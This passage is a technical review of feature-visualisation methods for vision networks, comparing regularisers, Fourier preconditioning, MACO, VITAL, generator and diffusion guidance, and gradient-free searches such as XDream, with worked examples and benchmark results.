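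Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the penalised maximum as the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $e^{f(x) - \lambda R(x)}$. The factor $e^{-\lambda R(x)}$ acts as an assumption about which images are likely, so the result mixes this assumption with the neuron's preference. They also point out that the most probable image can be unlike typical ones. In Gaussian noise centred on grey, for instance, the most probable image is blank, but samples almost never look blank.

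### Blurring between steps

Yosinski and colleagues also blur the image every few steps. Blurring multiplies the wave at frequency $k$ by a factor $b_k$, which is close to 1 for coarse waves and close to 0 for fine ones. Suppose a linear neuron's weights contain this wave with strength $w_k$, and the search blurs after every step of size $\eta$. The wave's strength in the image, $x_k$, then settles at

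$$x_k = \eta\,\frac{b_k}{1 - b_k}\,w_k.$$

If the blur keeps 90% of a coarse wave and 50% of a fine one, and the weights contain both equally, the final image contains nine times as much of the coarse wave as of the fine one. The same image maximises the activation minus a penalty of $\sum_k \frac{1-b_k}{2\eta b_k}|x_k|^2$. Blurring is therefore an L2 penalty with a different strength for each frequency, as *Feature Visualization* notes.

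Blurring leaves uniform brightness unchanged ($b_k = 1$), so the formula has no finite answer for it and the search needs a second limit. The settings Yosinski and colleagues liked best combine a blur of width 1 every four steps with an L2 decay of 0.0001.

Blurring and total variation suppress edges along with noise. A bilateral filter preserves edges better because it mostly averages pixels of similar value. Yosinski and colleagues also tried zeroing the pixels with either the smallest values or the least estimated influence on the neuron, so that only the main object would remain.

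"Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization" tested 300 random combinations of settings and chose four by eye. For the "gorilla" neuron, some of the four gave fine detail, some smooth shapes and some sparse outlines. The paper recommends looking at all four together. Since the neuron was the same each time, the differences in style came from the settings.

Good settings also depend on the target. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) used these regularisers on a layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, searching over the generator's compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. Judging by eye on the first 30 channels and the first 30 sparse autoencoder features, they found that single channels looked better with a total variation penalty, while the features looked better without one. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes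 a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. *SALVE* (2025) uses L2 and total variation penalties together with random transformations for features of the same kind.

### Random shifts, scalings and rotations

Another remedy is to look for an image that still activates the neuron after small random changes. The search maximises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[f(\tau(x))\big],$$

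where $\tau$ is a random transformation. At each step, the program draws a transformation, applies it to the image, computes the activation and follows the gradient back to the untransformed image. *Feature Visualization* gives a full recipe: pad the image by 16 pixels, shift it by up to 16, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees, shift it again by up to 8 pixels and crop the padding.

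For a linear neuron, averaging over shifts blurs the weights. Suppose the image shifts by 0 or 1 pixel with equal probability. A pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel reverses its sign half the time, so its average contribution is zero and it disappears from the preferred input, however strongly the weights contain it. A wave four pixels long keeps 71% of its contribution.

Nonlinear neurons can still respond to fine detail when the image is randomly shifted. On the ring of four pixels, the alternating pattern and the single edge both score 2 under square pooling when the filter (1, −1) moves two pixels at a time. After a shift of one pixel, the alternating pattern still scores 2, but the edge falls between two filter positions and scores 1. The averages are 2 and 1.5, so the search now leads to the alternating pattern, which is the finest on the ring. Random shifts therefore suppress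 patterns that depend on their exact alignment with the network's grid, which are often but not always fine.

Rotation suppresses fine detail most strongly near the edges of the image, because it moves points there the furthest. A rotation of 5 degrees moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, but hardly moves points near the centre.

The average has different maxima from the original activation, so these transformations also change the problem. If a neuron is sensitive to exact position, the final image understates that sensitivity. But the transformations may help the search escape a poor local peak. In one of Szokalski and Modrzejewski's examples, stronger transformations and a penalty on unusual means and variances turned a muddy texture into a cable-like structure, which matched the real images that activated the feature.

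These images can be useful even when they look unnatural. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained simple classifiers to find concepts in ResNet50's activations, then visualised what the classifiers had learned, using random rotations, scalings and crops. The image for "car" seemed to contain vegetation and pieces of road. Real images that matched the car classifier well also showed broad street scenes, which supports the idea that it had partly learned the background.

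### Fourier coefficients as coordinates

*Feature Visualization* takes a different approach, which changes how the search moves but not what it maximises. The program stores the image as a list of Fourier coefficients, $z$, one for each wave, and computes the pixels from them:

$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(s \odot z).$$

Here $z$ is what the search adjusts, $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and the scaling factor $s_k$ is smaller for finer waves.

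Suppose the gradient with respect to the unscaled wave is $g_k$. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to $z_k$ is $s_k g_k$. A step of size $\eta$ changes $z_k$ by $\eta s_k g_k$, which changes the wave in the image by

$$\eta\,s_k^2\,g_k.$$

If $s_k$ is 1 divided by the frequency, a wave with ten times the frequency changes a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. With the Adam optimiser, which evens out the step sizes, the difference is closer to tenfold.

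The direction of steepest ascent changes because "steepest" means the largest gain for a step of a given length, and the coordinates determine how long a step is. In pixel coordinates, equal changes to a coarse wave and a fine wave have the same length. In the rescaled coordinates, the change to the fine wave is longer, so it has to produce a larger gain to be as steep. In optimisation, this technique is called preconditioning. If no scaling factor is zero, every image still corresponds to exactly one $z$, so the local maxima are at the same images as before.

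The article chooses the factors so that all frequencies would have equal energy in natural images. The Fourier transform already removes correlations between positions, provided that neighbouring pixels are related in the same way everywhere in the image, but it leaves correlations between colours. To remove these, the article measures the colour covariance matrix $C$ and factors it as $C = LL^\top$ (the Cholesky decomposition). The search works with new colour coordinates $u$, and the displayed colours are $Lu$. A colour gradient $g$ then changes the displayed colours in the direction $Cg$, just as a whitened norm multiplies the gradient by the covariance matrix. If red and green have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, a gradient that is positive for red and zero for the other colours adds 0.9 times as much green as red.

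### Why the search reaches a different peak

Changing the step directions can change which local maximum the search reaches. Suppose an image consists of a coarse wave of strength $c$ and a wave of strength $d$ with twice the frequency, and the neuron computes

$$f = c^2 + d^2 - \tfrac12(c^4 + d^4) - 2c^2d^2.$$

Each wave excites the neuron on its own, but the last term makes them interfere when both are present. The response has equally high peaks at $(c, d) = (1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and their negatives. Small gradient steps from $(0.3, 0.4)$ lead to $(0, 1)$, because the fine wave starts out stronger and suppresses the coarse one. If the search divides each coefficient by its frequency, the fine wave's amplitude changes at a quarter of its former speed. The coarse wave then overtakes it, and the search from the same start ends at $(1, 0)$.

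A penalty can move or remove a peak. Subtracting $0.3d^2$ moves the fine peak from (0, 1) to (0, 0.84), and a coefficient above 0.5 removes it, so no start can lead there. Preconditioning leaves the fine peak at (0, 1), where another start could still reach it.

*Feature Visualization* leaves open whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also works as a regulariser. The images kept improving as the number of steps grew exponentially, which suggests the search was slow and had not converged. But preconditioning reduced fine patterns when all other regularisers were off.

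The effect of preconditioning depends partly on whether the neuron's activation has a maximum. Without a limit on the norm, a neuron with weights 3 and −4 has none. Plain gradient ascent from a blank image always moves in the direction (0.6, −0.8). If preconditioning gives the difference between the pixels a quarter of the step size it gives their average, the search always moves in the direction (0.26, −0.96). Taking more steps doesn't bring the two images together, so in this case preconditioning permanently changes the result, much as a constraint would.

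Preconditioning allows fine detail to build up if successive gradient steps keep adding it, as they do in newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made ten Fourier-based images for each of the 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more energy at high frequencies than the photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection for training image classifiers. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

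*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) favours coarse structure by changing the coordinates of the search. It builds the image from components with resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, which are enlarged to the same size, added together and passed through a function that keeps pixel values in range. The search adjusts all the components at once. The gradient for the single value in the 1 by 1 component is the sum of the gradients at all 50,176 positions, so overall brightness changes tens of thousands of times faster than in a pixel search with the same step size. Fine noise mostly cancels out when gradients are summed in this way.

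Fort and Whitaker used this method to generate images that match text descriptions, as judged by CLIP, a network that compares images with text. Searching over pixels produced noise. Random shifts, added noise and an ensemble of three networks produced some structure, but the picture became coherent only with the multi-resolution components. The energy of the generated images fell with roughly the square of the frequency, as it does in photographs. This comparison relies on a few displayed pictures and on descriptions of whole images, so it is weak evidence about hidden neurons.

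### MACO fixes the frequency magnitudes

Fel and colleagues replace the preference for coarse waves with a hard constraint. They write each Fourier coefficient as $r_k e^{i\varphi_k}$, where the magnitude $r_k$ is the strength of the wave and the phase $\varphi_k$ is its position. Their method, MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation), sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and searches only over the phases:

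$$\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\big].$$

MACO was motivated by experiments showing that people rely more on phase than on magnitude to recognise objects. It needs only two random transformations: added noise and crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. The search takes 256 steps.

The norm constraint and MACO are closely related. If $\hat{x}_k$ is the coefficient of wave $k$, they require

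$$\sum_k |\hat{x}_k|^2 = \rho^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad |\hat{x}_k| = r_k \text{ for every } k.$$

The norm constraint fixes only the total energy, so the search can distribute it among the waves, whereas MACO fixes the energy of each wave. All MACO images therefore have the same norm, and none can activate the neuron more than the best image of that norm. One could also run MACO as projected gradient ascent by resetting every magnitude to $r_k$ after each step and keeping the phases.

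If we ignore the random transformations, the MACO image for a linear neuron whose weights have Fourier coefficients $\hat{w}_k$ has coefficients $\hat{x}_k = r_k \hat{w}_k/|\hat{w}_k|$. It combines the phases of the weights with the magnitudes $r_k$ of an average photograph. Blurring the weights changes their magnitudes but not their phases, so a neuron that depends on fine detail can have the same MACO image as a neuron with a blurred copy of its weights.

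More information is lost under square pooling with circular convolution, where the activation depends only on how much energy the image has at each frequency. MACO fixes these energies in advance, so every allowed image gives the same activation and the gradient is zero. Without random transformations, the search returns its random starting image. Projected gradient ascent at fixed norm would find the grating that most activates such a neuron.

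An image with natural magnitudes and random phases looks like clouds, so Fel and colleagues go too far when they argue that the constraint keeps the images within the space of natural images. The constraint also forces every image to contain the full contrast of a photograph, including contrast that isn't needed to activate the neuron. To hide irrelevant regions, Fel and colleagues average the gradients over the search and make areas with small gradients transparent, which affects only the display.

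### The MACO benchmark

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the Fourier method and with a pixel search, both using ten kinds of random transformation. They made 500 images per method, each for a different ImageNet class, on two vision transformers (FlexiViT and ViT) and a convolutional network (ResNetV2). The plausibility distance measures how far an image is from real images of its class in the network's intermediate layers. FID compares the distribution of all the generated images with that of real ones, using features from another network. Transfer accuracy is the share of images that other classifiers assign to the intended class, averaged here over the six classifiers tested.

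| Measure | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility distance (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| | Pixels | 247 | 269 | 346 |
| Transfer accuracy (higher is better) | MACO | 81% | 64% | 91% |
| | Fourier | 40% | 40% | 38% |

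MACO did best on every measure, although its FID on ResNetV2 was less than 2% better than that of the Fourier method. An ordinary photograph of the class would also score well on all three measures, though it explains nothing about the network. Plausibility and FID measure realism, which gives MACO an advantage because it takes its magnitudes from real photographs. Transfer accuracy is higher for images with features that many classifiers share. If a network has learned an unusual shortcut, an image that reveals it may well score badly. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that each measure is insufficient alone and that revealing such shortcuts may require an unnatural spectrum. The measures also apply only to class outputs, not to hidden neurons.

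None of the measures includes how strongly the image activates its target. In a separate test on FlexiViT, MACO's images reached a class score of about 5.1. Removing the random crops raised the score to 8.2, and removing the added noise as well raised it to 11.7, while FID worsened from 208 to 325. The more realistic images therefore activated the target less strongly.

### VITAL matches the activations of real images

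In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) search for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of 50 real images, instead of maximising the neuron's activation. For a class neuron, the real images are random photographs of the class. For a hidden neuron, they are the 50 image patches that activate it most, each from a different photograph.

For each channel, the method sorts the activations at all positions and compares them with the sorted activations of the real images. If a channel has activations of 3, 1 and 5 in the generated image and 2, 4 and 0 in a real one, the targets are 2, 0 and 4. The loss is the average squared difference, which is 1 here. Sorting ignores position, so the channel may respond anywhere in the image, but a pattern that appears too often produces too many high activations and increases the loss. Small L2 and total variation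 penalties remove the remaining noise.

A hidden neuron's top patches may also contain things that don't affect the neuron, such as grass behind an animal. To reduce their influence, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the target neuron before matching.

ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class images to the intended class, compared with 29.4% for MACO and 21.3% for the Fourier method. VITAL's result follows almost automatically from its design, because ResNet50 computes its class scores from the average activation of each channel in the last block, and matching the sorted activations also matches these averages. CLIP, a more independent test, recognised 66.6% of VITAL's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. On one vision transformer, CLIP recognised VITAL's images more often than real photographs (68.2% against 64.8%), so an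 image can score well on this measure by being typical of its class, whether or not it explains the network.

MACO's 29.4% is hard to reconcile with Fel and colleagues' finding that other classifiers recognised 82% to 97% of its images for ResNetV2. The two studies used different versions of ResNet and different image sizes, and such details clearly matter. When Görgün and colleagues increased MACO's resolution from 224 to 1,024 pixels, its accuracy on ResNet50 fell to 2.1%.

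They also tested 90 hidden neurons in ResNet50, comparing generated images with the 50 real images that activated each neuron most. The probability that a generated image activated the neuron more strongly than one of these real images did was 0.26 for MACO, 0.31 for the Fourier method and 0.56 for VITAL. MACO and the Fourier method are designed to maximise activation, yet their images usually activated the neuron less than the top real images did. One possible reason is that both methods maximise the average activation over random transformations, while the test probably used the whole image. Any study could detect this failure with little effort by comparing the activations of its generated images with those of the top dataset examples.

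Although VITAL has an advantage on hidden neurons, its targets come from the top real images, so its results are limited by the dataset and are unlikely to show a strong pattern that no photograph contains. It also loses local detail and renders complex scenes poorly, such as those for "ambulance" and "vacuum cleaner". VITAL takes about 40 seconds to produce a class image and two to three minutes for a hidden neuron, compared with less than 30 seconds for MACO.

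### Visualising DINOv3

Jensen (2026), in *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, applied these methods to DINOv3, an image network trained without labels, and searched for images that match a chosen direction in its output. Random crops and other transformations suit this network because it was trained to give similar outputs for different versions of the same photograph. Jensen also used a total variation penalty and let an untrained transformer produce the pixels. A picture made from the output for an alpine photograph showed mountains, snow and a lake. But the generated pictures had stronger colours and higher contrast than the originals, and some objects were duplicated or in the wrong place. Jensen attributes much of this to the generation method.

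Zhou and colleagues tested 100 sparse-autoencoder features in a convolutional version of DINOv3. They tuned each method to activate the features about as strongly as the top four real images did. MACO reached this level, which it had not done on ResNet50, but its images often contained fine artefacts. MACO's constraint allows these artefacts because it limits only the total energy at each frequency, and the phases can still concentrate that energy in one place. On one automatic measure of image quality, MACO scored 0.42 and a new method that uses a trained image generator scored 0.58. The measure does not assess how well an image explains the feature.

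MACO remains in use. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to make one image for all the neurons that contribute to a prediction, by maximising the sum of their activations.

| Method | What it constrains or changes | Bias in the image | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed norm on pixels | Total energy | None towards natural images | Fine noise in deep networks |
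| L2 penalty | Total energy, through the score | Low contrast | Fine noise, or a blank image if too strong |
| Total variation | Differences between neighbouring pixels | Flat, smooth areas | Removes edges and fine texture |
| Blurring between steps | Energy at high frequencies | Soft, coarse shapes | Removes edges |
| Random transformations | Average activation over altered copies | Patterns that tolerate small changes | Hides sensitivity to exact position |
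| Fourier coordinates and decorrelated colours | Speed of the search in each direction | Coarse waves and common colour changes | Fine noise returns in newer networks |
| MACO | Energy at each frequency | The spectrum of an average photograph | Hides frequency preferences and adds irrelevant texture |
| VITAL | Distribution of activations in several layers | Typical features of the chosen real images | Misses what the dataset lacks and loses local structure |

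## What changes when a generative model supplies the images, or no gradient is used?

Penalties and MACO describe natural images with a few simple statistics, such as the energy at each frequency. An image generator trained on photographs captures much more, including how edges join into objects. It is a network $G$ that turns a list of numbers $z$, called a code, into an image. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels to maximise

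$$f(G(z)).$$

Suppose $g$ is the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, and the matrix $J$ holds the rate at which each pixel changes with each code value. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is $J^\top g$, so a small step of size $\eta$ along it changes the image by about $\eta JJ^\top g$. Rescaling Fourier coefficients changes the search direction in a similar way but can still produce any image, whereas a generator with 4,096 code values can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible colour images with 154,587 pixel values. The generator therefore also constrains the search, and nobody can write down exactly which images it excludes.

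For example, among images of norm 1, the neuron with weights of 3 and −4 on two pixels responds most strongly to (0.6, −0.8), with a response of 5. Suppose a generator can only produce images of norm 1 in which no pixel is darker than grey. Its best image for this neuron is (1, 0), with a response of 3. That is also its best image for a neuron with weights of 3 and −1, and for one that ignores the second pixel. The main objection to generators is that the image may reflect what the generator can produce more than what the neuron responds to most strongly.

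### A generator that inverts a classifier

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) used a generator that reconstructs photographs from their activations in CaffeNet, an eight-layer image classifier. The generator's input, called the code, is the 4,096 activations in fc6, CaffeNet's first fully connected layer. The generator was trained to match the photograph's pixels, to produce activations similar to the photograph's in an earlier layer of CaffeNet, and to make its reconstructions hard to distinguish from photographs for a second network, which was trained to tell them apart.

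To visualise a neuron, the method maximises

$$f(G(z)) - \lambda\|z\|, \qquad \lambda = 0.005,$$

and clips every code value to the range from 0 to $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is that value's standard deviation over real photographs. The lower limit is 0 because fc6 uses ReLUs. This is projected gradient ascent again, with a box in code space as the constraint. Clipping improved the images substantially, probably because it keeps the code close to those the generator learned from.

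The results also depended on which layer the generator inverted. Generators that invert early layers reconstruct photographs more accurately, but in this search they produced repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each early-layer activation describes only a small region, so the search has to coordinate many regions without information about the whole image. An fc6 activation depends on the whole image, so fc6 codes gave more coherent objects.

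The generator worked well for a scene-classifying network with almost the same architecture as CaffeNet, although the generator was trained on ImageNet, where most photographs show objects. The images were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet-50. This could be because these architectures differ more from CaffeNet, or because gradients pass less well through deeper networks.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the search settings that gave the best-looking images. They found no correlation between how strongly an image activated the target neuron and how recognisable it was, so a clear picture is not evidence that the search found an image that strongly activates the neuron.

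### Sampling a variety of images

This method tends to produce nearly the same composition from every random start. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, it kept drawing a close-up of one plant against a green background. Nguyen, Yosinski and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the maximisation with a procedure based on sampling. Each step changes the code by

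$$\epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(z) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(y \mid z) + \text{noise of size } \epsilon_3.$$

The first term moves the code towards more common codes, the second raises the probability of the target class $y$, and the noise keeps the search from settling on one image. For a hidden neuron, the neuron's activation replaces the class probability. With a Gaussian $p(z)$ and no noise, the rule becomes the earlier method without its clipping.

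For example, suppose two code values have independent standard normal distributions and the score added to $\log p(z)$ is $2z_1$. The sum is highest at (2, 0), so every maximisation ends there. Samples are also centred on (2, 0), but their $z_2$ values keep the original mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, which shows that the neuron doesn't depend on $z_2$.

The first term requires the gradient of $\log p(z)$, which is unknown for real codes. A denoising autoencoder can estimate it. If this network turns a noisy code $z$ into a cleaned code $R(z)$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, then

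$$\nabla \log p(z) \approx \frac{R(z) - z}{\sigma^2}.$$

For a standard normal code value, the best possible denoiser returns $z/(1+\sigma^2)$. The estimate is then $-z/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is close to the exact gradient, $-z$, when the noise is small.

A separately trained autoencoder brought little improvement. The best version used the generator itself, followed by the classifier layers that turn its image back into a code, as the autoencoder, with $\epsilon_1$ set to $10^{-5}$, $\epsilon_2$ to 1 and $\epsilon_3$ to $10^{-17}$. The images were much more varied, but noise that small can hardly explain why. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the variety to the learned prior. Because they tuned the three terms separately, the proportions of different images among the samples do not reliably estimate how often each kind activates the neuron.

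### Guiding a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, use a neuron's gradient to steer these steps. Their neurons are models that predict the responses of real cells, and these models have only learned from clean images. At each step the method therefore estimates the final image from the noisy one, $x_t$:

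$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon(x_t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

Here $\epsilon(x_t)$ is the noise the diffusion model predicts, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 for a clean image towards 0 for pure noise. The method computes the neuron's response to $\hat{x}_0$, takes the gradient of that response with respect to $x_t$, rescales the gradient to length 1 and multiplies it by a chosen strength. Increasing the strength raises the response but makes the images less natural. The diffusion model needs no retraining.

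The comparison with gradient ascent used models of 90 neurons in macaque V4, an intermediate visual area. One model took its features from a ResNet-50 trained to classify photographs. The other was a smaller network trained only on the neurons' responses, with an attention mechanism that can change which part of the image a neuron reads from. Both methods fixed the image norm at 25 and kept the best of three runs. Gradient ascent took 1,000 steps and blurred the gradient. The table gives the mean response predicted by models trained separately from those that guided the search.

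| Model that guided the search | Model that measured the response | Gradient ascent | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | ResNet | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| ResNet | Attention | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Attention | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | ResNet | 4.42 | 5.50 |

The first difference is not statistically significant, but the other three are. Diffusion images gave responses 19% and 24% higher when the architecture changed. Each took 46 seconds on average, compared with 219 for gradient ascent.

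These results favour diffusion for images that must work outside the model used to produce them. They don't show that diffusion activates the models guiding the search more strongly, because the table leaves out those models' responses. Gradient ascent may have activated them more by exploiting quirks that the other models didn't share. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can hide a model's biases. If a model responds to strange noise, a diffusion image may not show that.

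### Diffusion methods from 2025 and 2026

EnergyDPS, the generator-based method that Zhou and colleagues compared with MACO on DINOv3, works in a similar way. They aim to sample images with probability proportional to $p(x)e^{\beta f(x)}$, where $p(x)$ is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. They ignore the neuron's gradient once its activation passes a chosen limit, so a few extreme activations don't dominate.

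Four people rated sets of images for the same 100 sparse-autoencoder features, without knowing which method had made them. They scored how clearly the images in each set shared a concept, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92, but the raters disagreed about the size of the gap. One rater's averages were 2.90 for EnergyDPS and 2.77 for MACO, while another's were 3.57 and 1.02. Images can clearly share a concept that is not the one the feature responds to, and the ratings did not measure this. EnergyDPS took 96 seconds per image, twice as long as MACO.

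Other methods search over text prompts for an image generator. *DEXTER* (2025) optimises a prompt for Stable Diffusion so that the resulting image activates the chosen neurons. This gives an explanation in words, but it limits the search to what a prompt can convey. Zhou and colleagues tried DEXTER on one DINOv3 feature and reached an activation of 1.4, compared with about 15 for other methods. This is weak evidence, because they tested only one feature and had developed a competing method, but DEXTER could plausibly fail on patterns that are hard to name.

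When the network under study is itself a diffusion model, it can provide the starting image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski generate a picture while artificially strengthening the target feature, then use gradient ascent to improve the picture's compressed version. They add noise suited to the generation step at which they measure the feature. A search that starts from such a picture may keep details the feature doesn't need, so it would help to compare the result with one from a random start.

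### Separating the neuron from the generator

Nguyen and colleagues tested the main objection in their work on CaffeNet. They kept the same generator but trained three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. For one network, they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order. For another they swapped the colour channels, and for the third they blurred the photographs. For the altered classes, the search produced cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail. For the ordinary classes, the images often had coherent objects, realistic colours and sharp detail.

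The generator therefore doesn't force natural layout, colour and sharpness on every neuron. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream* (2021) explains that codes unlike those used in training can produce patterns that resemble no object. But three alterations cannot show that the generator can draw everything a neuron might prefer. Nguyen and colleagues found that the generator drew human and animal faces poorly for hidden neurons. The later sampling method also did poorly on captions about people or giraffes, which were not among the generator's training classes.

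Zhou and colleagues guided the diffusion model with both a feature and a text description of a great white shark underwater. As they strengthened the text guidance, the content of the images changed greatly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. The activation can therefore leave much of an image undetermined, and a generator's biases could also influence the image without noticeably lowering the activation.

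A more practical check is to repeat the search with a different generator. Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces. One image-quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and another hardly changed. They conclude that a narrow prior can distort the explanation. It is more important to know whether both generators produce the same pattern for the same feature.

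Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, compared the fc6 generator, which they call DeePSim, with BigGAN, which draws realistic objects. DeePSim's images look more like textures, but it reconstructs arbitrary photographs much more faithfully than BigGAN, which tends to draw an object whatever the target is. In artificial networks, the two generators' images for the same neuron were more similar than images for different neurons. In monkeys, the paired images often differed as a whole but shared local details, such as a curved edge.

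DeePSim reached higher activations than BigGAN in every network layer tested, even the one that classifies objects. Wang and Ponce attribute this to the networks' known bias towards texture. Another possible explanation is that DeePSim can draw more patterns, and it learned to do so from a classifier's activations. The comparison can't separate these explanations for artificial networks. Wang and Ponce acknowledge that the generators differ in architecture, training and code, and say they didn't test which difference matters.

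For the two-pixel neuron, a generator that can only draw pixels no brighter than grey gives (0, −1) as the best image, with a response of 4, while the first generator gave (1, 0), with a response of 3. These images look unrelated, but each contains part of the neuron's preferred input. A search without a generator finds that input, (0.6, −0.8), with a response of 5, so both generators were too restrictive.

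In a deep network, searching without a generator may return noise, so images from MACO or another method without a trained prior are often easier to compare. If the same pattern appears with all the methods, it probably comes from the neuron. Agreement between generators trained on the same photographs is weaker evidence, because they may share biases. If the images differ but activate the neuron equally, the parts that differ may not affect its activation, or the neuron may respond to several unrelated patterns.

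The generator's contribution is easier to see with an untrained network, because realistic detail in the images cannot come from anything the network learned. Much of that detail probably comes from the generator. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (2021) combined a generator with a method that needs no trained prior. That method shows the neuron 2,500 random patterns of blurred spots and adds the patterns together, weighting each by the neuron's response. It repeats this 100 times, each time adding new spots to the current result.

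### Searching without a gradient

Gradient-based methods require access to the network's weights, or at least to software that returns gradients. If only responses are available, one could estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time. For a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, a single estimate would take 154,588 evaluations. Searching a generator's 4,096 code values instead would reduce this to 4,097, but 10,000 images would still allow only two steps. Gradient-free methods therefore usually search a generator's codes and base each update on the responses to a whole group of images.

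Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested a method of this kind, designed for recordings from animals. It normally combines the fc6 generator with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of codes by selection. One generation of a typical genetic algorithm works like this:

1. Turn every code into an image and record the neuron's response.
2. Keep the codes with the highest responses.
3. Combine pairs of codes to make new ones, usually choosing codes with high responses more often.
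4. Change some of the new values at random, which is called mutation.

For example, suppose the response is the sum of a code's first two values. The codes (2, 0, 1) and (1, 3, 0) then give responses of 2 and 4. Recombination can take the first value from the first code and the rest from the second, making (2, 3, 0), which gives 5. Mutation might then change this to (2, 3.4, 0), which gives 5.4. The study of untrained networks used 50 codes per generation, kept the best five and made the other 45 by recombination.

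CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) keeps a probability distribution instead of a population. It draws codes from a Gaussian with mean $m$, covariance $C$ and step size $s$:

$$z_i \sim \mathcal{N}(m,\, s^2 C).$$

CMA-ES ranks the codes by response and moves the mean to a weighted average of the best ones. It then stretches the covariance along directions that have led to improvement and adjusts the step size. For example, suppose it searches directly over the two input pixels of the neuron with weights 3 and −4. It starts from a mean of (0, 0) and draws (1, 0), (0, −1), (−1, 0) and (0, 1), which give responses of 3, 4, −3 and −4. Averaging the best two with equal weights moves the mean to (0.5, −0.5), where the response is 3.5. Later samples spread out more along that diagonal.

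A full covariance matrix for 4,096 code values has about 8.4 million separate entries, far more than a few thousand responses can determine. Wang and Ponce sometimes restricted the search to about 500 directions that account for most of the visible variation in DeePSim's images, which leaves about 125,000 entries. This made the search more efficient without changing its outcome. The step size also has to suit the generator, so they started at 3.0 for DeePSim and at 0.06 to 0.12 for BigGAN.

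### XDream's results on artificial networks

Xiao and Kreiman tested XDream on 100 neurons in each of four layers of seven networks, 2,800 neurons in all. The networks were CaffeNet, two ResNets, three Inception networks and a network with CaffeNet's design trained on scenes. Each search ran for 500 generations of 20 images, or 10,000 images in total. They compared the results with the photograph that activated each neuron most among more than 1.4 million from ImageNet.

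For CaffeNet's "goldfish" neuron, the best of 10,000 random photographs gave an activation of 30.67, the best in the whole collection gave 40.55, and XDream reached 72.42. XDream's images significantly outperformed the best photographs in 26 of the 28 layers. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where its images did not significantly outperform even the best of 10,000 random photographs.

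The activation depended little on the starting codes. It varied by less than 10% (one standard deviation) across ten random starts, although the final images differed. Starting from the 20 best photographs helped only in higher layers. Starting from average or poor photographs was about as good as starting at random.

Several generators that inverted different layers of the classifier were equally good at activating neurons in the output layers, and a generator trained on scenes did about as well as the one trained on ImageNet. These results concern how strongly the images activated the neurons, not how the images looked.

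To test whether XDream recovers a known preference, Xiao and Kreiman built artificial neurons with an excitatory centre and a suppressive surround. XDream's images were confined to the centre and matched its size. For a neuron built to prefer horizontal structure in the centre and vertical structure around it, the image showed both. These tests are better evidence of accuracy than high activations because the correct answer is known, but they cover only simple patterns.

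The best optimiser depended on the layer and on noise. Xiao and Kreiman compared the genetic algorithm with a gradient estimated from small changes to the code and with natural evolution strategies, which also adapt a distribution of codes. They did not test CMA-ES. Without noise, the genetic algorithm did best in CaffeNet's two earlier layers but not in the two later ones. They then added random variation like that of real neurons, which fire a different number of times each time the same image is shown. With this noise, the genetic algorithm was at least as good as the alternatives in every layer, while the estimated-gradient method often failed to find good images.

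XDream's images beat the best photograph for around half the neurons in every CaffeNet layer tested except the last, even when a good image produced only about five spikes (electrical pulses) per presentation.
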